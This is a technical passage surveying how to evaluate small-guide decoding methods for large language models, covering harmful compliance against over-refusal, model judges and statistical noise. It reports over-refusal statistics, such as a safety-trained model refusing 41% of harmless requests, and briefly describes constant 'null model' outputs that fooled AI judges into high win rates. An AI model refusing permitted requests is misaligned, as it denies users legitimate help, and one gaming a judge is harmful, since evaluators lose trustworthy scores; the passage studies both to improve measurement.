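Developers tune models partly to make them safe, so a guide that transfers the effects of its tuning should also transfer some of its caution. The natural baseline is a large model that has itself been safety-tuned. The comparison needs two scores, one for harmful compliance (helping with a harmful request) and one for over-refusal (refusing a harmless one).

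### Two error rates and a trivial control

Training that reduces compliance with harmful requests often increases over-refusal, which tests that use only harmful requests can't detect. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7B reasoning model before and after two kinds of safety training. The original model refused 1.6% of a set of harmless requests, and the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

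At the extreme, a one-line program that replies "I can't help with that" to everything will never help anyone do harm. It costs nothing to run and belongs in every safety table as a trivial control. These are its scores on the tests in this section:

| Test | Score | Better | Always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Share of toxic continuations | Lower | 0% |
| just-eval-instruct, safety part | Rating from 1 to 5 | Higher | 5, or close to it |
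| XSTest, harmless prompts | Share refused | Lower | 100% |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | Share refused | Higher | 100% |

ToxiGen, described earlier, asks the model to continue a list of hateful statements. The safety part of just-eval-instruct has 200 safety-critical requests, and a language model rates how safe each answer is. An unhelpful refusal can get full marks on either benchmark.

XSTest catches the trivial control of refusing every prompt, because it includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Its other 200 prompts are harmful. Pooling the two sets into one accuracy figure would hide the problem, since always refusing would score 44% and always complying 56%. Papers also differ on whether a higher score is better. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports the share of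 harmless prompts that the model did not refuse, even partially, so its best score of 0.96 means that the model wrongly refused 4%. Gan and colleagues also report XSTest as an accuracy, but their figures conflict between tables.

A slightly less trivial control refuses at random. Take a system that complies with a share $h$ of harmful requests and refuses a share $f$ of harmless ones, and make it refuse a random fraction $q$ of everything it receives. The new rates are

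$$h' = (1-q)\,h \qquad f' = f + q\,(1-f)$$

With $h$ at 20%, $f$ at 5% and $q$ at 30%, harmful compliance falls to 14% and over-refusal rises to 33.5%. A safety method that makes this exact trade has learned nothing about which requests are harmful. For the reasoning model above, going from 1.6% to 41.2% is what a coin that refused 40% of requests would do, and the coin would also cut harmful compliance by 40%. (The coin would refuse ordinary questions just as often, which the trained model presumably doesn't.)

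Counting every non-refusal on harmful prompts as unsafe can also overstate harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same answers with one model that detects harmful content and another that detects compliance. Compliance was generally more common than harm, so many answers were safe without being refusals. For a 1B Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling over five rounds of training while compliance rose.

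### What ToxiGen and just-eval can show

The toxicity test that Liu and colleagues used for proxy-tuning separates untuned models from the other systems but can't rank those other systems. With a 7B guide, proxy-tuning reduced toxic continuations from 67.4% to 0.0% for Llama-2-70B and from 70.4% to 0.1% for the 13B model. The 7B guide scores 0.0% by itself, as do the directly tuned 13B and 70B models, and the one-line program would too.

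The outputs Liu and colleagues print suggest how the combined system gets its score. Given a list of insults about disabled people, the 13B base model adds another, while the proxy-tuned version declines to continue and explains that everyone deserves respect. That's a good response, but every prompt in this version of the test calls for a refusal, so the test can't detect a system that refuses too much. ToxiGen also includes neutral statements about the same groups. Running the models on those and counting refusals would show whether they refuse harmless prompts too.

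Proxy-tuning's average gap closed also includes a score of 100% on ToxiGen. Without ToxiGen, the 70B average falls from 87% to 84%, recalculated from the printed scores. The change is small, but a fifth of the headline figure comes from a test that a model could pass by answering every prompt with the same sentence.

Fei and colleagues tested nudging on the safety part of just-eval-instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. They report that nudging makes the large base models much safer, and about as safe as the tuned models. Their chart of these scores also shows nudging doing about as well as the tuned models on helpfulness and other qualities. The ratings for ordinary instructions make it unlikely that the nudged models refuse everything.

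This is still weak evidence about the large model's contribution. The tuned models include the small guides, so a guide could match their safety without the large model. The safety prompts also leave out harmless requests that sound dangerous, where an over-cautious guide would cause unnecessary refusals. Such refusals happen in practice, as when the prompted OLMo model refused coin-flip questions.

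A guide can also fail to make the base model safer. Gan and colleagues' Qwen guides failed with Qwen base models on six benchmarks, including XSTest and the safety part of just-eval-instruct. Each pair of guide and base model therefore needs its own safety test, even when the guide is safety-tuned.

### A curve instead of a point

Mitchell and colleagues come closest to measuring both sides at once, in the experiment that mixes the contrast terms of a helpful and a harmless 7B guide. With a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the combined logits are:

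$$s_{\text{large}} + \lambda\,(s_{\text{helpful}} - s_{\text{small}}) + (1-\lambda)\,(s_{\text{harmless}} - s_{\text{small}})$$

The system optimizes only for helpfulness at $\lambda = 1$ and only for harmlessness at $\lambda = 0$. GPT-4 judged how helpful the answers were and what share of them were harmful at several values in between. Plotting these two scores against each other gives a curve, and the always-refusing program is in the corner where both are lowest.

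Mitchell and colleagues plotted helpfulness against harm in two curves, one with the 70B base model as the large model and one with the 7B base model in its place. Helpfulness is higher on the 70B curve at every level of harm, which they call a Pareto improvement.

The 7B curve is a more useful baseline than it first appears. When the large model is the same as the small untuned model, the two cancel, and the formula reduces to

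$$\lambda\,s_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{harmless}}$$

which is just the two guides mixed together. So this experiment does include the guides on their own, and the 70B base model improves on them. The price is four models in memory with 91 billion parameters between them, compared with 14 billion for the two guides.

A whole curve is fairer than a single point because every system can be set to be more or less cautious. Suppose a guided system gives harmful answers to 10% of requests and scores 60 for helpfulness, while a safety-tuned model gives harmful answers to 5% and scores 55. If the guided system is made cautious enough to match the 5% rate, it is the better system only if it still scores above 55. The original two scores for each system don't show whether it would, and an author who reports only one of them can make either system look better.

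The directly tuned model needs a curve too, and Mitchell and colleagues don't have one at 70B. Producing it would take several training runs with different safety data. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) varied the number of safety examples and found that more of them made the model safer but eventually increased over-refusal. It also varied the ratio of harmful to harmless examples in preference training. Tuning a 70B model at three or four such settings would show whether the guided curve comes close to the tuned one. A 70B base model prompted with instructions of varying strictness could be added with less compute.

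The choice of harmless prompts also affects the curve. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, most of the extra refusals came from harmless prompts written to resemble attempts to get around a model's safety training. These prompts look more suspicious than XSTest's, and a system that does well on XSTest can still refuse many of them.

### How guidance can miss

Guided systems could remain unsafe because of how they choose tokens. The failures described here are inferences from this mechanism, since the experiments above don't measure them separately.

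Nudging calls the guide only when the large base model's highest next-word probability is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.4 and the base model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.7, the base model writes that word without calling the guide. The same can happen at every later word. A low probability is a sign that the base model can't predict how an assistant would respond, not that the answer is harmful. A base model trained on many pages of instructions for something harmful may give their next words a high probability.

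The nearest measurement is Fei and colleagues' analysis of where tuned and untuned models disagree. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the positions that tuning had changed, so it could miss up to a fifth. The thresholds they recommend, 0.3 and 0.4, catch at most the same number. They analyzed ordinary tasks, where missing a position might remove a friendly opening, but missing one on a harmful request might remove the refusal.

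Missing the opening of a response matters more than missing a later word. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) explains that tuned models often rely on their first few tokens to refuse, and that a model that has started to comply tends to keep going. A guide first consulted in the middle of a harmful answer may well continue it.

The opposite failure occurs when the guide starts a refusal and the base model doesn't complete it. Nudging normally takes one word from the guide and then returns control to the base model. The guide might supply "I" as the start of "I cannot help with that", and the base model might continue with high confidence, "would start by". Even after a longer opening such as "Unfortunately," the base model can still give an answer.

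Nudging partially guards against this because it keeps the guide's whole 16-token draft when the draft reaches the end of the answer. The guide can therefore finish a refusal of one short sentence alone. A longer refusal, with apologies and suggested alternatives, would not fit in the draft, and only its first word would be used. If this reasoning is right, nudged models should be safer with guides that refuse briefly than with guides that refuse at length, which would be easy to test.

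Proxy-tuning adjusts every token, whether or not the base model is uncertain, but the adjustment can be too small to overcome a strong preference. If the large base model puts a harmful opening 5 logits above a refusal, and tuning shifted the small model 3 logits toward the refusal, the harmful opening stays 2 logits ahead.

One remedy is to call the guide when the two models disagree. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, measure the disagreement as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities:

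$$I = \tfrac12 \sum_w \left|\,P_{\text{large}}(w) - P_{\text{guide}}(w)\,\right|$$

If the large model gives "Sure" 0.95 and the guide gives "I" 0.9, $I$ is about 0.9 out of a possible 1, whereas nudging would measure only the large model's confidence, which is high here. The system adds up $I$ over successive tokens, giving older values less weight, and consults the guide when the total passes a threshold. Before answering, the large model rates how risky the request is, and the guide gets 90% of the weight for risky requests but only 10% for the rest, so it can rarely change the outcome if the large model fails to recognise a harmful request.

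Two counts would show how common these failures are: harmful answers in which the base model's first word was above the threshold, and answers that begin as a refusal and end by complying. Both need only the saved outputs and the base model's probabilities.

### TUSA: more helpful, sometimes less harmless

In TUSA, a system from Zhu and colleagues, a small supervisor checks a proposed word only where the supervisor is confident and the word is informative. The models TUSA steers are already instruction-tuned. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, TUSA refuses to help create a deceptive online persona. The supervisor checked nine of the 58 tokens, including "assist", "deception" and "illegal", but not "I can't", which the large model wrote unaided.

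On three sets of harmful or sensitive prompts, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, automatic judges rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Each score is again TUSA's share of wins minus its share of losses. For the overall preference score, TUSA wins only if its answer is better on both counts and loses only if it is worse on both. Averaging the printed results over five steered models and the three sets gives this:

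| TUSA compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steered model alone | +10.7 | +11.4 | +11.5 |
| ConfPO (preference training) | +9.4 | +9.0 | +9.8 |
| MARA (supervisor checks every token) | +11.6 | −2.1 | +4.8 |

TUSA makes real gains over the steered model in both helpfulness and harmlessness. Compared with MARA, it mostly gains helpfulness but loses some harmlessness, as happens in nine of the 15 comparisons. The largest drop in harmlessness is with Mistral-7B v0.2 on BeaverTails, where harmlessness falls by 19.6 points and helpfulness rises by 28.9. The same pattern appears in three of the 15 comparisons with the steered model, where harmlessness falls by at most 1.6 points, and in five of those with ConfPO.

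The paper's headline safety gain of "up to 15.6%" over MARA comes from one of these trades. On SafeRLHF with Mistral-7B v0.1, TUSA is 36.2 points more helpful than MARA and 5.5 points less harmless. Of 199 answers, 61 were better than MARA's on both measures and 30 were worse on both, and the difference is 15.6% of the total. The other 108 count as ties. Based on the separate totals for each measure, 74 of those were more helpful but less harmless, and 33 were the reverse.

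Zhu and colleagues' strict rule does what they intended, which is to stop a model from winning by refusing everything. A model that always refused would be safer and less helpful nearly every time, so it would mostly tie. But the rule also discards the 74 answers that became less safe. Rewarding helpfulness on harmful prompts is also awkward, because a more useful answer to a dangerous question may be a worse one. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, would measure helpfulness better, but TUSA's tests don't include XSTest.

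ConfPO is meant to represent training the large model directly, but it looks like a weak baseline. Zhu and colleagues trained it for one pass at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, far below the usual range for this kind of training. TUSA's lead over ConfPO is often almost the same as its lead over the untrained model. With Mistral-7B v0.1, for example, the preference scores are both 13.6 on SafeRLHF, and 17.0 and 16.6 on BeaverTails. The training may therefore have changed the model very little.

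### Guided and safety-tuned models of the same size

Wang and colleagues give a more complete comparison with direct safety tuning. They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already made safe in ordinary use, and wanted it to also be able to stop a harmful answer after starting one. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, on data that teaches this and used it to guide the larger model. As a reference, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat itself on the same kind of data.

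Their method, SSD, mixes the two models' probabilities:

$$P = P_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(P_{\text{guide}} - P_{\text{large}})$$

In a trial with the 13B Chat model, a large fixed $\alpha$ badly hurt its maths performance and a small one added too little safety, so SSD adjusts to how well the two models agree. The guide drafts the text, and after every seven tokens the system counts how many of its drafted tokens were accepted. When agreement is good, $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the system chooses mainly among tokens that both models rank highly. When agreement is poor, $\alpha$ rises to 0.8 and the system allows any token that either model ranks highly, so it can choose a refusal that only the guide favours.

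The comparison also includes SafeDecoding, an earlier method whose guide is a safety-tuned copy of the 7B model. The last row is the trivial control, added here:

| System | Harmful answers to plain requests | Wrong refusals, AI judge | Wrong refusals, string matching | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 20.0% | 26.8% | 15.9 |
| With the 1.1B guide (SSD) | 0% | 20.8% | 30.4% | 13.7 |
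| With a 7B guide (SafeDecoding) | 0% | 28.4% | 65.6% | 14.6 |
| Directly safety-tuned | 0% | 29.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |
| Always refusing | 0% | 100% | 100% | about 0 |

On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, guiding adds two wrong refusals and direct tuning adds 24, by the AI judge's count. This difference is probably not due to chance. The guided system also keeps slightly more of the model's general quality. Both approaches make the model much more robust to manipulated prompts.

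String matching, which searches for typical refusal phrases, counts more wrong refusals than the judge in every row. It more than doubles SafeDecoding's figure and reverses the order of SafeDecoding and direct tuning. The judge's count is probably better, since an answer can contain "I cannot" and still be useful, but a paper that reported only one count could reach a different ranking.

The first column can't rank the methods, just as ToxiGen couldn't, because Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused all 330 plain harmful requests in one of the two test sets. Vicuna-7B is less cautious, so the same requests do separate the methods. It gave harmful answers to 10.3% of them, compared with 3.9% when its prompt included examples of refusals, 0.9% with the guide and 0% after direct tuning. But Wang and colleagues ran XSTest, which measures wrong refusals, only on Llama-2-7B. Neither model therefore has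 an informative comparison of both harmful answers and wrong refusals on plain requests. There are also no scores for the 1.1B guide alone, so we can't tell whether the combination judges requests better than the guide does.

The tuned reference may also be weaker than it should be. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, direct tuning cut its GSM8K score from 81.8 to 10.3, while the guided version scored 75.2. A loss that large looks more like a failed training run than the trade-off between safety and usefulness they take it to show. They kept an existing recipe's default settings for Llama-2 and Vicuna but adjusted the learning rate for the small guide.

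A safety-tuned model might do better if it is trained with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that full fine-tuning on safety data alone severely damaged general performance, and that the resulting models often refused harmless instructions. Training with LoRA on only harmful requests paired with safe responses made the models much safer with little loss of general performance. LoRA is therefore the obvious baseline for a paper like Wang and colleagues'.

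Even LoRA doesn't always remove the problem. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) compared a contrastive decoding method with a LoRA-tuned 7B model that answers questions about images. The tuned model got better at judging whether a request was safe in context, but it also rejected more harmless requests. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, with methods that steer a model's internal activations. Preference optimisation gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in most settings. Its effect on over-refusal varied between models, while two of the steering methods stayed closer to the original model's behaviour.

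In these results, guidance does better on wrong refusals and direct tuning does better on harmful answers, but part of guidance's advantage may come from poorly tuned references. The comparison is also getting harder to make. Shen and colleagues, who reused Wang and colleagues' small guides, found that Qwen3-8B was already close to the best possible safety score in several of their tests before any guide was added. A guide can do little to reduce harmful answers from such a model, but it can still add wrong refusals.

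## Model judges, small test sets and tuned settings

A request for advice or a short story has no answer key, so researchers studying model combination often use another language model to grade the answers. This model judge either rates each answer separately or picks the better of two. Mitchell and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge for emulated fine-tuning, and Fei and colleagues used GPT-4o for nudging. Judges can systematically favour some kinds of answer, and their scores vary at random. Random variation also affects tests with an answer key, especially when researchers use few questions or try many settings and report the best.

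### What the judge might be rewarding

Fei and colleagues found that most of the words their guides inserted were formatting or transitions, such as "Great", "1." and "Here", while the base model wrote most of the facts and reasoning. If a judge gives higher marks to long answers with numbered lists and a polite opening, a combined system can outscore its base model without being more useful.

In one of their printed examples, the user asks whether forcing people to change passwords every few months helps with security. Raw Llama-2-70B answers no, calls the practice a waste of time and money, and then starts generating new questions. The nudged system also answers no. It introduces itself as a helpful assistant, tells the user "you are correct" although the user only asked a question, gives reasons, recommends two-factor authentication and offers more help. The reasons and the recommendation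 improve the answer. The greeting and the closing offer may also raise the score, and a single rating can't separate their effect from that of the better content.

Mitchell and colleagues tried to prevent one form of this bias with a reminder in GPT-4's instructions that longer responses aren't necessarily better. The reminder is sensible, but it doesn't measure how much bias remained.

### Length-controlled win rates

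AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for length after the judging. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression that predicts whether the judge will prefer a model's answer to the reference answer. In simplified notation, it is

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(a + b\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{difference in length}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right) + c\,d_x\right)$$

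The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The coefficient $a$ measures how good the model is relative to the reference, and $b$ measures how much length affects its chances. The difficulty of instruction $x$ is $d_x$, and $c$ sets how much that difficulty matters for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions.

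Suppose $a$ is −0.5, $b$ is 1, the difficulty term is zero and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The length term is then 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is 56%. Without the length term, the predicted chance falls to 38%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible:

| Model | Win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled |
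|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |

The correction works very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo. Asking the other two models for detail still adds about 12 points, though the detailed answers may also have been better. Across models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

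The method corrects only for length, so lists and greetings can still affect the scores. It also needs each model to write both short and long answers, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If a guided system almost always writes more than the reference, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how its short answers would have scored. The paper suggests also prompting the model for shorter or longer answers.

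### Constant answers that win

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed how badly a judge can fail by building "null models" that return the same text whatever the user asks. The best one reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified real model had 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Because the text was short, length control raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

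The winning text was an attack that made the judge misidentify what it was grading, and no guide would write one by accident. Zheng and colleagues also tried constant replies that only praised their own quality, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. Style without an answer therefore didn't work on this judge, although style could still raise the score of a real answer.

Newer judges seem less sensitive to length, but the results vary by judge and study. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench and measured a length bias below 0.011 for every one, about a tenth of the effects reported in 2023. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers and found large differences between judges: three favoured the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44, Claude slightly favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that length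 explained 13 to 17% of the differences between systems' scores on public benchmarks. Some of this effect may be deserved, because longer answers can contain more useful material.

These studies used different tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. A researcher should measure the bias of the judge and scoring instructions they are using. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a simple way to do this by showing the judge two identical answers and counting how often it prefers one. A judge also has to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The judge in the paper's main study passed the identical-answer test but failed at this, while other configurations could distinguish good answers from bad ones but failed the identical-answer test.

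A judge with low length bias and consistent verdicts may still give a high score to a text crafted to exploit it. It takes almost no work to add a baseline to the results table that gives the same polite reply to every prompt, and a high score for that baseline would be a clear sign that the judge can be exploited.

### A style control

Length is only one part of a guide's style. A more direct control is to give the base model's own answer the guide's style and have the judge score it again:

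1. Cut the base model's answer where it starts inventing new questions.
2. Have the guide, or another model, rewrite it with the guide's usual opening, layout and closing, adding and correcting nothing.
3. Have a person or a different model list the claims in both versions, and discard any rewrite that changed them.
4. Have the judge score the original, the rewrite and the combined system's answer, without labels and in random order.

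If the three average scores are $B$, $B'$ and $C$, the share of the gain that style can explain is

$$\frac{B' - B}{C - B}$$

If the scores were 3.2, 4.0 and 4.3, style would explain 0.8 of the 1.1-point difference, or 73%. For the password question, the rewrite could add a greeting and an offer of help but not the missing reasons, so the nudged answer would still get credit for giving them.

The main risk is that the rewriting model fixes mistakes while it restyles the answers. Running the control in reverse helps, by stripping the combined system's answers down to plain prose and measuring how far their scores fall. The evaluation should also count discarded rewrites, because the answers that are hardest to restyle may be the worst.

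This control works better for open-ended questions than for maths problems. In maths, an opening such as "let's solve this step by step" can change the reasoning that follows, and rewriting a finished answer can't reproduce that effect.

### The smallest difference a judge can resolve

Even an unbiased judge can't reliably detect very small differences. Anand measured this limit using about 350,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. Nine judges rated 42 systems on questions from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and a slightly different set on questions chosen to separate the systems. Each judge rated every answer three times.

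The calculation starts with the error in a system's average score. With $q$ questions, $j$ judges and $r$ repeated ratings, the variance of that error is

$$V = \frac{V_{\text{question}}}{q} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{j} + \frac{V_{\text{both}}}{q\,j} + \frac{V_{\text{repeat}}}{q\,j\,r}$$

Here $V_{\text{question}}$ reflects systems doing unusually well or badly on particular questions, and $V_{\text{judge}}$ reflects judges favouring particular systems. The next term covers the tastes of particular judges on particular questions, and the last covers random variation between repeated ratings. The smallest detectable difference between two systems, or the floor, is then

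$$\text{floor} \approx 1.96\sqrt{2V}$$

The factor of 2 is there because both systems' scores contain error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence.

More questions can't remove the judge term, because it doesn't contain $q$. The published variances for MT-Bench show how much this matters. The judge term here comes from the paper's reliability limit for a single judge, and the sum leaves out the variation between repeated ratings:

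| Source of error | Variance | One judge, 30 questions | One judge, 800 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and question | 0.286 | 0.0095 | 0.0004 |
| System and judge | 0.029 | 0.0293 | 0.0293 |
| All three together | 0.267 | 0.0089 | 0.0003 |
| Resulting floor | | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Using 27 times as many questions lowers the floor by only about a fifth. The paper reports 0.63 at 30 questions, a figure that includes the variation left out here.

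Anand then collected the improvements that published papers claimed on judge-scored benchmarks. Sixty were measured on rating scales that could be converted to 0–5, and their median was 0.28 points. With each benchmark's usual number of questions, the floors ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, all above that median. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's floor.

Nudging and prompting had very similar scores on open-ended instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Multiplying a difference on that scale by 5/4 converts it to the 0–5 scale:

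| Difference | On the 1–5 scale | On the 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting over nudging, Llama-2 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Prompting over nudging, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Nudging over prompting, OLMo | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| URIAL over a bare template, Llama-2-7B | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Lowest measured floor | | 0.41 |
| Highest measured floor | | 1.24 |

The three differences between nudging and prompting are best treated as ties. The URIAL prompt's benefit over a bare template is larger than even the highest floor. Model judges can therefore show that a base model needs some kind of help, but they can't easily rank two good ways of helping it.

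The floors come from other questions and scoring instructions, so they are only a rough guide here. They may be too high, because judges probably disagree less about two systems with the same base model than about two unrelated systems. Anand's panel of nine also included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and results were more reliable with only the six current judges. Using MT-Bench's own scoring instructions improved reliability too.

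A floor also covers more than whether one judge would repeat its result. GPT-4o might score the prompted Llama-2 model 0.15 higher every time, while another judge scored the nudged one higher. A second judge might reveal that disagreement, but more runs with GPT-4o wouldn't.

Ratings of single answers also bunch near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Asking which of two answers is better avoids much of this bunching, and Anand found that judges disagreed much less on these comparisons. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair has to be judged in both orders.

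Comparisons also have a floor, about 9.8 points for one judge on 805 questions. Weak-to-strong search with Zephyr raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate by 3.5 points, well below that floor. The result still deserves some weight because search beat best-of-N in all ten pairings of guide and steered model, and a floor for one comparison doesn't account for that consistency. However, all ten pairings used the same judge.

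### Checking GPT-4 against people

Mitchell and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, against human workers on 100 questions from ELI5. They used answers from Falcon-40B-Instruct because GPT-4 found a factual error in about half of them. The workers and GPT-4 each counted the errors in every answer, and the researchers then recorded only whether each count was above zero.

GPT-4 and the other fact-checker agreed 61% of the time, which isn't much better than the roughly 50% expected from independent guessing. The researchers carefully examined 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about 61% to 92%, so GPT-4 was probably the better fact-checker.

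If the same rate held for all 39 disagreements, GPT-4 would be right on at most 91 of the 100 answers and the workers on at most 70. These are upper limits because both could be wrong where they agreed.

The check supports GPT-4's factuality scores more than its helpfulness scores. Whether an answer contains an error is a fairly definite question, and politeness should affect that judgment less than a rating of user satisfaction. All the answers also came from one tuned model, so the check can't show whether GPT-4 scores a plain base-model answer and a polished combined answer by the same standard. A better test for model combination would use answers from all the systems in the paper and hide which system wrote each one.

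Agreement between model judges is no substitute for checking them against human judgments. On an older set of summaries, Anand found that model judges were more consistent with one another than human experts were, but the judges identified only 23 to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 18.8% by chance.

### Ten successes against fifteen

A gain on a small test set can disappear on the full one, even when style is not in dispute. Gan and colleagues' headline 50% gain for BlendIn over nudging was a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on 100 XSTest prompts, with a Llama guide and a Gemma base model. On the full test set, the same pair scored 0.90 with both methods.

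Ten and fifteen successes are too few to tell the methods apart. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{100}} = 0.05 \pm 0.09$$

The interval runs from about 4 points worse to 14 points better. Detecting a real difference of this size four times out of five would take roughly 680 prompts per method, but XSTest has 450.

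Both methods answered the same prompts, though, so a paired test is more appropriate. It ignores prompts where both succeeded or both failed, and asks whether the remaining ones favour one method more than a fair coin would. Running this test requires the results for each prompt, but the totals limit the possibilities:

| Only BlendIn succeeded | Only nudging succeeded | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
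| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.42 |

The top row is the best case for BlendIn, in which it kept all ten of nudging's successes and added five. Even then, the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so no pattern of individual results could make the difference between 10 and 15 successes significant on this test.

The scores also change from 0.10 to 0.90 between the two tables. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large, so the scoring probably differed. The full-set score has a margin of ±0.037, which corresponds to about 250 prompts, the number of harmless prompts in XSTest. That score may be the share of harmless prompts that the system answered.

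If the smaller table counted refusals instead, nudging's 0.10 would match its 0.90 exactly, and BlendIn's increase to 0.15 would be a loss. But this doesn't explain the result for the Qwen guide with the Llama base, where nudging scored 0.03 on the sample and 0.52 on the full set. It is also odd that, in the smaller table, the 1B Llama and Gemma guides score 0.94 and 0.96 alone, while the directly tuned large models score only 0.15 and 0.14. The 50% figure can't be used as evidence of an improvement until the scoring is clear.

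Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the full-set gains are modest and "do not consistently reach statistical significance". In the main table, BlendIn beats nudging in 10 of 18 comparisons and ties the other 8. That pattern would be unlikely if the methods were equally good and the results were independent, but the comparisons share models and questions. The full-set results are consistent with a real benefit of zero to two points, which is much less impressive than 50%.

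### Choosing the winner after seeing the scores

"Up to 50%" is also the largest of 18 results, and luck tends to inflate the largest result. Suppose two methods are equally good and give different verdicts on ten of 100 prompts. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3 points. Across 18 independent comparisons like this, the largest difference in the new method's favour would average nearly 6 points. A paper should report the average over all its model pairs, or choose the main pair before running the test.

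The same thing happens when researchers choose a setting using test scores. If five thresholds work equally well and their scores have independent standard errors of 3 points, the best of the five will score about 3.5 points too high on average. If the baseline gets only one setting, the new method appears to win by that amount.

Settings can matter far more than the choice of method. Gan and colleagues varied BlendIn's threshold for the Qwen guide and Llama base, on what they describe as the full test sets:

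| Threshold | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 (default) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

On GSM8K, changing the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 20 points. In the paper's other full-set table, BlendIn and nudging both score 0.29 for this pair. That table also uses the default threshold, so its GSM8K score for BlendIn conflicts with the 0.12 reported here. Comparing the best row here with untuned nudging would show a large gain, but most of it would come from the tuning.

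Gan and colleagues recommend choosing settings on a separate validation set of 100 examples. Their basic procedure tries three blending weights and then three thresholds, which takes about half an hour. Using separate data is right, but a score near 50% on 100 examples has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the procedure will often pick the wrong setting. Nudging also has a threshold, which should be tuned the same way.

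Fei and colleagues chose nudging's thresholds by benchmark results, which probably inflated the scores only a little, because performance was fairly steady at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. For open-ended instructions, they raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 for Gemma-2 and to 0.5 for OLMo because higher values helped, but they kept the competing prompt fixed. OLMo is also the only family in which nudging scored higher on those instructions, by 0.03.

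Selection can favour a baseline too, as it did for emulated fine-tuning in the sentiment test of weak-to-strong search.

Every method should get the same number of tuning trials, and none should be tuned on the test data. If nudging gets five thresholds, the prompted base model should get five prompts, proxy-tuning five weights, and the guide alone five prompts or decoding settings. Researchers choose the best setting for each method on validation questions, then run each method once with that setting on the test questions. Equal numbers of trials aren't perfectly fair, since some methods have more settings that matter, but they remove the most obvious advantage, which is extra tuning.

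### Measuring a gain where there is none

A measured null is the gain that an evaluation shows when nothing has improved. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured one for self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They evaluated an unchanged copy of Qwen3-8B in the same way as the trained models, so any apparent gain in the copy had to be measurement error.

Between two initial runs of the unchanged model on 200 maths problems, both with greedy decoding, six answers went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Servers process requests in batches, which can change the output even though greedy decoding should give the same answer each time. In a separate test, processing one request at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

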